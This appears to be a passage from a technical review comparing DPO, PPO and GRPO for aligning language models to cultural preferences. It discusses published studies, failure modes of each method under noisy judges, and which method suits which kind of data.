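| CARE | DPO, KTO, SimPO | Native speakers' ratings | Chinese, Arab, Japanese | 7–9 billion | GPT-4o with a reference answer |
| Zhang, Milli and colleagues | SFT, DPO, GRPO | GPT-4o's choices | Two value dimensions, no particular country | 8 and 70 billion | The same judge |
| Feng and colleagues (CulFiT) | SFT, DPO | Match with reference texts | Worldwide | 7 and 8 billion | Knowledge questions |
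| Ali and colleagues | DPO, GRPO | Participants' ratings | United States, Germany | 1–14 billion | GPT-4o-mini |
| CultureRL | SFT, GRPO | Survey norms, applied by GPT-4o-mini | Nine countries | 3 billion | Surveys, abuse detection |
| Zhang and colleagues (CARB) | GRPO | 17 existing reward models | Arabic, Chinese and Spanish prompts | 8 billion | GPT-4o's grades |
| Yuan and colleagues (CRISP) | GRPO | Reward models, some trained on AI-graded answers | 19 cultures | 4 and 8 billion | Social situations, graded automatically |
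| Luo and colleagues | DPO, PPO, GRPO | World Values Survey answers | 14 countries | 8 billion | Two surveys |

GRPO appears in six of these studies, DPO in five and PPO in one. DPO and GRPO have therefore been tried for culture, but PPO has hardly been tried. A limited search, mainly of preprints up to September 2026, found no study that used PPO with a reward model learned from a community's own comparisons. Oh and colleagues come closest, presenting PPO as the intended use of their country-specific reward models, but they train no policy.

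Counting studies also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Only CARE and Ali et al. trained on people's judgments of actual answers, and neither describes fitting a reward model to them. In the standard RLHF pipeline, people compare answers, a reward model learns from those comparisons, and a policy learns from the reward model. This pipeline is therefore almost untested with judgments from the target community.

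### All three methods on survey questions

Luo and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer survey questions as a described person, such as a married woman in Nigeria. Each description gave a country and up to four attributes: gender, education, residence and marital status. The researchers scored how well the probabilities the model gave to each answer option matched real respondents' answers.

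With one attribute specified, the untrained model averaged 81.25. DPO raised this average by 0.31 points and GRPO by 2.60, while PPO lowered it by 0.83. Adding anthropological reasoning to the prompt, without training, raised it by 0.39 points, slightly more than DPO.

GRPO's lead depends heavily on the test. All the training data came from the World Values Survey. For 11 countries, Luo and colleagues tested the models on a different survey, the International Social Survey Programme. For Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria, which that survey did not cover comparably, they used a held-out part of the World Values Survey. The changes below come from averaging their country scores for descriptions with two attributes.

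| Method | Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria (same survey as training) | The other 11 countries (different survey) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 74.66 | 83.09 |
| DPO | +1.66 | −0.07 |
| PPO | −0.66 | −1.15 |
| GRPO | +9.39 | +0.40 |
| ACE-Align | +8.38 | +3.46 |

The three African countries account for about 87% of GRPO's total gain. GRPO may have taught the model more about the survey than about the countries. But the African countries also started with the lowest scores and had the most room to improve, and the table can't distinguish between these explanations. GRPO lowered Mexico's score by 3.4 points.

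ACE-Align, Luo and colleagues' own method, trains the model to predict the most common answer and to reproduce how the distribution of answers shifts when one attribute changes, for example from man to woman. It uses no preference pairs or rewards. A model trained only on the most common answer scored 0.95 points below the untrained one. When the goal is to match a known distribution of survey answers, fitting that distribution directly seems more sensible than turning it into preferences first.

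PPO's poor result is not strong evidence against PPO, because the method has many settings and a bad choice of any of them can spoil a training run. The experiment also used survey data, so it doesn't show how PPO would perform with a reward model trained on comparisons of written advice.

### Ali and colleagues' comparison of DPO and GRPO

Ali and colleagues report that DPO clearly performed best. They trained seven models on participants' ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness, then had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers.

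| Method | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO | −0.020 | +0.029 |

DPO's effect was about eight times as large as GRPO's on toxicity and three times as large on emotional awareness. Both methods used the same number of ratings, but in different formats. For DPO, the higher-rated answer in each pair became the chosen one, and pairs from both dimensions went into one dataset. For GRPO, each rating became a reward between 0 and 1. An answer received 1.0 if the participant strongly disagreed that it was toxic, and 0 if they strongly agreed.

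This conversion works for the stored answers, but GRPO trains on new ones. Ali and colleagues do not explain how their reward function obtained a human rating for an answer that no participant had seen. If the software gave every new answer the rating of the stored answer to the same prompt, all the rewards in a group would be equal, so the advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from them.

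Their general-knowledge results suggest that GRPO changed the models very little. On 1,000 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, no model's accuracy moved by more than 0.2 percentage points after GRPO, compared with up to 2.2 points after DPO on the same two dimensions. MMLU doesn't measure toxicity, so these shifts don't show which method worked better, but a model that has learned something new usually changes on unrelated questions too. A low learning rate or a strong KL penalty could also have limited GRPO's effect. Either way, the eightfold difference may be mostly due to GRPO having barely trained the models.

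All the models were trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. This makes experiments on seven models practical, but the ranking could change if developers train all the weights.

The comparison is also weak evidence about how well the methods learn cultural preferences. Nearly everyone wants less toxic answers, so a method could be very good at reducing toxicity and still fail to learn that one community prefers indirect refusals and another prefers frank ones.

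A more useful result for cultural data is that combining two goals weakened DPO's effect on toxicity. DPO trained on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, compared with 0.159 when the dataset also included emotional awareness. Participants rated 20.8% of the emotionally aware answers as toxic too, so the same answer could be preferred for emotional awareness and rejected for toxicity. Pairs labelled for politeness and pairs labelled for honesty could conflict in the same way if developers mixed them without recording which was which.

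The direct comparisons disagree. DPO did far better in Ali and colleagues' study, GRPO did better in Luo and colleagues' study, and the two were fairly close when Zhang, Milli and colleagues trained on diversified answers to PRISM prompts. In each study, the data and the reward differed as much as the algorithms did.

### How DPO fails on weak cultural data

DPO learns only from the answers in its preference pairs. If people in the target community would ask an aunt to pass on a refusal, but no answer in the pairs mentions this, the loss does not favour it. The policy may still generalise from related answers, but developers have no way to steer it towards that answer.

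The loss also leaves room for unintended change, because it depends only on how the two answers move relative to each other. In the earlier example, training raised indirect response B from 25% to 40% and lowered frank response A from 75% to 60%, which gave an implied probability of 0.67 that an annotator prefers B. Suppose training instead lowers B to 20% and A to 30%. With β at 1, the implied probability is

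$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{0.20}{0.25} - \log\frac{0.30}{0.75}\right) = \sigma(\log 2) = 0.67$$

The loss is the same even though the policy now gives the preferred answer less often. Half of the policy's answers are now neither A nor B, and the pair gives no information about whether those answers are good. This risk is one reason to compare the policy's new answers with those in the dataset, even when accuracy on stored pairs keeps rising.

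CARE used DPO on answers that came mostly from other models, and its gains were modest. CulFiT suggests that DPO can also help considerably on its own when the preference pairs target known mistakes. On CulFiT's own test, Llama3.1-8B did about as well with DPO alone (an F1 of 70.9) as with SFT alone (70.8). On CulturalBench, however, SFT alone did better (71.9% against 69.1%). Both tests mostly measure knowledge, for which SFT's examples of the right answer are useful.

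### How PPO and GRPO fail

PPO and GRPO are attractive for cultural data mainly because they let the policy try answers that aren't in the stored data. For example, the policy could suggest sending the message through an aunt. But training will favour that answer only if the scorer rates it highly, and the scorer may never have been trained on a similar one.

PPO and GRPO also handle errors that affect every answer to a prompt differently. Suppose a reward model gives answers to Hindi prompts 1 point more than equally good answers to English ones. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the extra point disappears. PPO subtracts the value model's estimate of the reward. Until the value model learns to predict the extra point, ordinary answers to Hindi prompts score above that estimate, and PPO reinforces them. With only a few hundred prompts per language, this could affect much of the training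 run.

GRPO has a different weakness, which came up with CultureRL's judge, in that it can give a single scoring error a large weight. If a judge wrongly scores one of eight equally good answers −1 and the rest +1, the misjudged answer gets an advantage of about −2.65 and the others about 0.38 each, so it weighs as much as the other seven combined. In a group of *G* answers where one scores lower and the rest tie, the advantages are always −√(*G* − 1) and 1/√(*G* − 1). A larger group therefore gives a single error more weight, with an advantage of −7.9 when *G* is 64. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a wrong score of 0.99 would produce the same advantages as one of −1.

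Random errors mostly cancel out over many prompts, but errors that depend on the kind of answer do not. Suppose frank and indirect refusals are equally good, but the judge wrongly rejects 10% of the frank ones and 30% of the indirect ones. To see where this leads, one can use a result from *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026). It proves that GRPO without clipping, in the limit of very large groups, reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the standardised reward:

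$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_t(x)}{\sigma_t(x)}\right)$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards under the current policy. If the reference policy gives both kinds of refusal equally often and β is 0.1, the policy ends up giving frank refusals about 780 times as often as indirect ones. Training with a judge that is right on 80% of these answers overall can therefore nearly eliminate indirect refusals, even though they are an acceptable custom.

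### GRPO can discard the size of a majority

Even with a perfect reward model, the same formula can discard how much better one kind of answer is than another. Suppose a group contains four frank and four indirect refusals, and all the refusals of each kind have the same score. The mean is halfway between the two scores, and the standard deviation is half the gap between them, so the advantages are +1 and −1 however large the gap is.

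Suppose β is 0.1 and both answers start out equally likely. For a community that splits 55 to 45, as in the earlier example, the standard objective would produce the more popular answer about 7 times as often as the other. For a community that splits 95 to 5, it would produce the more popular answer almost every time. With GRPO, one step of the formula above makes the more popular answer about 485 million times as likely as the other in both communities.

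Clipping, small groups and noise make real training less extreme. Groups whose answers are all of one kind also give no signal, so the KL penalty can pull the policy back toward the reference model. But standard GRPO is unlikely to preserve information about how divided a community is, even if developers have measured it well. The variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation keeps the size of the reward gap, as does PPO if developers don't rescale rewards separately for each prompt.

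*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way to train directly towards a target distribution of answers. GRPO needs an external reward, and the paper derives one from the logarithm of an estimated target probability for each final answer. Suppose the reference policy gives frank refusals 80% of the time and the developers want 60%. Under the standard objective with β at 1, rewards of log 0.27 for a frank refusal and log 0.73 for an indirect one would produce a 60 to 40 split. The software must be able to classify each answer, which is easier for survey options than for advice that mixes candour with tact.

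### Exploration has limits too

PPO and GRPO can reinforce only answers that the policy generates. If one answer in a thousand includes the suggestion to send word through an aunt, about 0.8% of groups of eight answers will contain it. With CultureRL's 500 prompts per country, that is about four groups in one pass through the data.

Developers can raise these odds with a round of SFT on a few examples. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) instead uses hints in CuRIL, a method for training a model to judge translations of social media posts. CuRIL inserts cultural knowledge at the start of the model's reasoning, excludes those words from the update, and gradually removes the hints so that the model has to supply the knowledge itself. Judging a translation is a different task from giving advice, but in both, sampling more answers doesn't help much if the policy lacks the knowledge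 to write a good one.

### Explanations for the gap

Unreliable rewards are the best-supported reason to be wary of PPO and GRPO. The general reward models in the CRISP experiments did worse than random selection on CultureForest. In CulFiT, Feng and colleagues say they designed their own scoring method partly because cultural text is hard to reward reliably. But unreliable rewards only partly explain which methods researchers choose, since they have used GRPO repeatedly despite this problem.

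Missing preference data explains why so few studies of any kind are based on human judgments. Guo and colleagues found human preferences in only two of 20 earlier datasets. Still, Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons, so *Whispers of Many Shores* (Feng, Chan and colleagues, 2025) overstates the difficulty when it calls large-scale annotation across cultures "nearly impossible". A lack of data also can't explain why researchers choose DPO over PPO, because the preference pairs that DPO needs can also train a reward model for PPO.

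Computing requirements do help explain that choice. By a common rule of thumb, a model in training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter and a frozen one about 2. If every model has 8 billion parameters, DPO needs about 144 gigabytes, GRPO 160 and PPO 288, not counting the memory used to process and generate text. The eight A40 processors used for CARE have 384 gigabytes in total, so PPO could just fit, and LoRA would lower all three figures. Zhang and colleagues give cost-efficiency as a reason for choosing GRPO for their 17 training runs.

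Simpler methods also compete well, so researchers may see little reason to use reinforcement learning. Prompting did about as well as DPO in Luo and colleagues' comparison, slightly better with one attribute specified and slightly worse with two or three. SFT on all nine countries matched the average of CultureRL's single-country models. *Whispers of Many Shores* instead tunes soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed before the user's text, and describes them as easier than reinforcement learning and needing fewer resources. Its cultural alignment score is weak support for using them, though. The score counts how many of the system's simulated cultural experts came from regions the system itself had marked as relevant, so an answer could get full marks and still offend the user.

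Multiple-choice benchmarks may also have influenced the choice of optimiser, but there is less evidence for this. CulFiT, by Feng and colleagues, criticises earlier tests for relying on multiple-choice questions, which are prone to bias from the order of the options and miss much of what an open answer involves. SFT on correct answers is an obvious way to prepare for a test with one correct option. But software can also check the chosen option automatically, which should make GRPO easier to use. The benchmarks therefore explain the neglect of open-ended advice better than they explain the choice of optimiser.

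Companies may have run many of the missing experiments without publishing them. They have users in many countries, annotation budgets and the hardware for PPO, which makes this plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. PPO may also be rare in cultural work for reasons that have little to do with culture, since researchers in other areas moved to DPO and GRPO at the same time.

### Which method suits which data

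The available comparisons don't justify a general ranking of DPO, PPO and GRPO, so developers should choose based on the data they have collected and whether they can keep collecting it.

| What developers have | Reasonable first choice | What to check before training |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred good example answers | Prompting, then SFT | Whether the model already gives such answers when told about the user's situation |
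| A fixed set of human preference pairs | DPO | Whether the paired answers differ on the intended value, and whether the policy could plausibly write the chosen ones |
| Written norms or facts that software can check | GRPO with a checker | Whether the checker's errors fall more heavily on one kind of answer |
| A reward model, and annotators who can label new answers during training | GRPO | Whether the reward model agrees with new annotators on the policy's own answers |
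| Survey distributions and no written answers | SFT on the full distribution | Whether the result holds on a different survey |
| A measured split within the community | DPO with every judgment kept, or GRPO without division by the standard deviation | Whether repeated samples from the policy show anything like the intended split |

PPO is hard to recommend as a first choice for single answers, because it needs a value model and has not yet shown a benefit on cultural data. It could be worth using in long conversations, where an early remark may cause offence several turns later. A value model could help identify the remark responsible, but no study in the table tests whether PPO helps in this setting.

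For most projects with human comparisons and a limited budget, DPO is the safest place to start. It doesn't need an untested scorer to judge the policy's new answers, and a failed run costs little. If the DPO model never produces a custom that the community considers important, developers should first add answers containing it to the training data. Switching to GRPO would leave the same gap in the data, and the scorer would not have been trained on the custom either.

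Developers can estimate how much of the training signal would be noise before a GRPO run. They can fit two reward models to comparisons from separate halves of the annotators, score the same groups of eight answers with both, and correlate the scores within each prompt. If the two models are equally noisy and their errors are independent, a correlation of 0.3 means that about 70% of the variation in each model's scores within a prompt is noise, which GRPO would turn into full-sized updates. A correlation across all prompts could hide this noise, because both models could give higher scores to the same prompts but rank the answers within a prompt differently, such as the possible refusals to send to the cousin.
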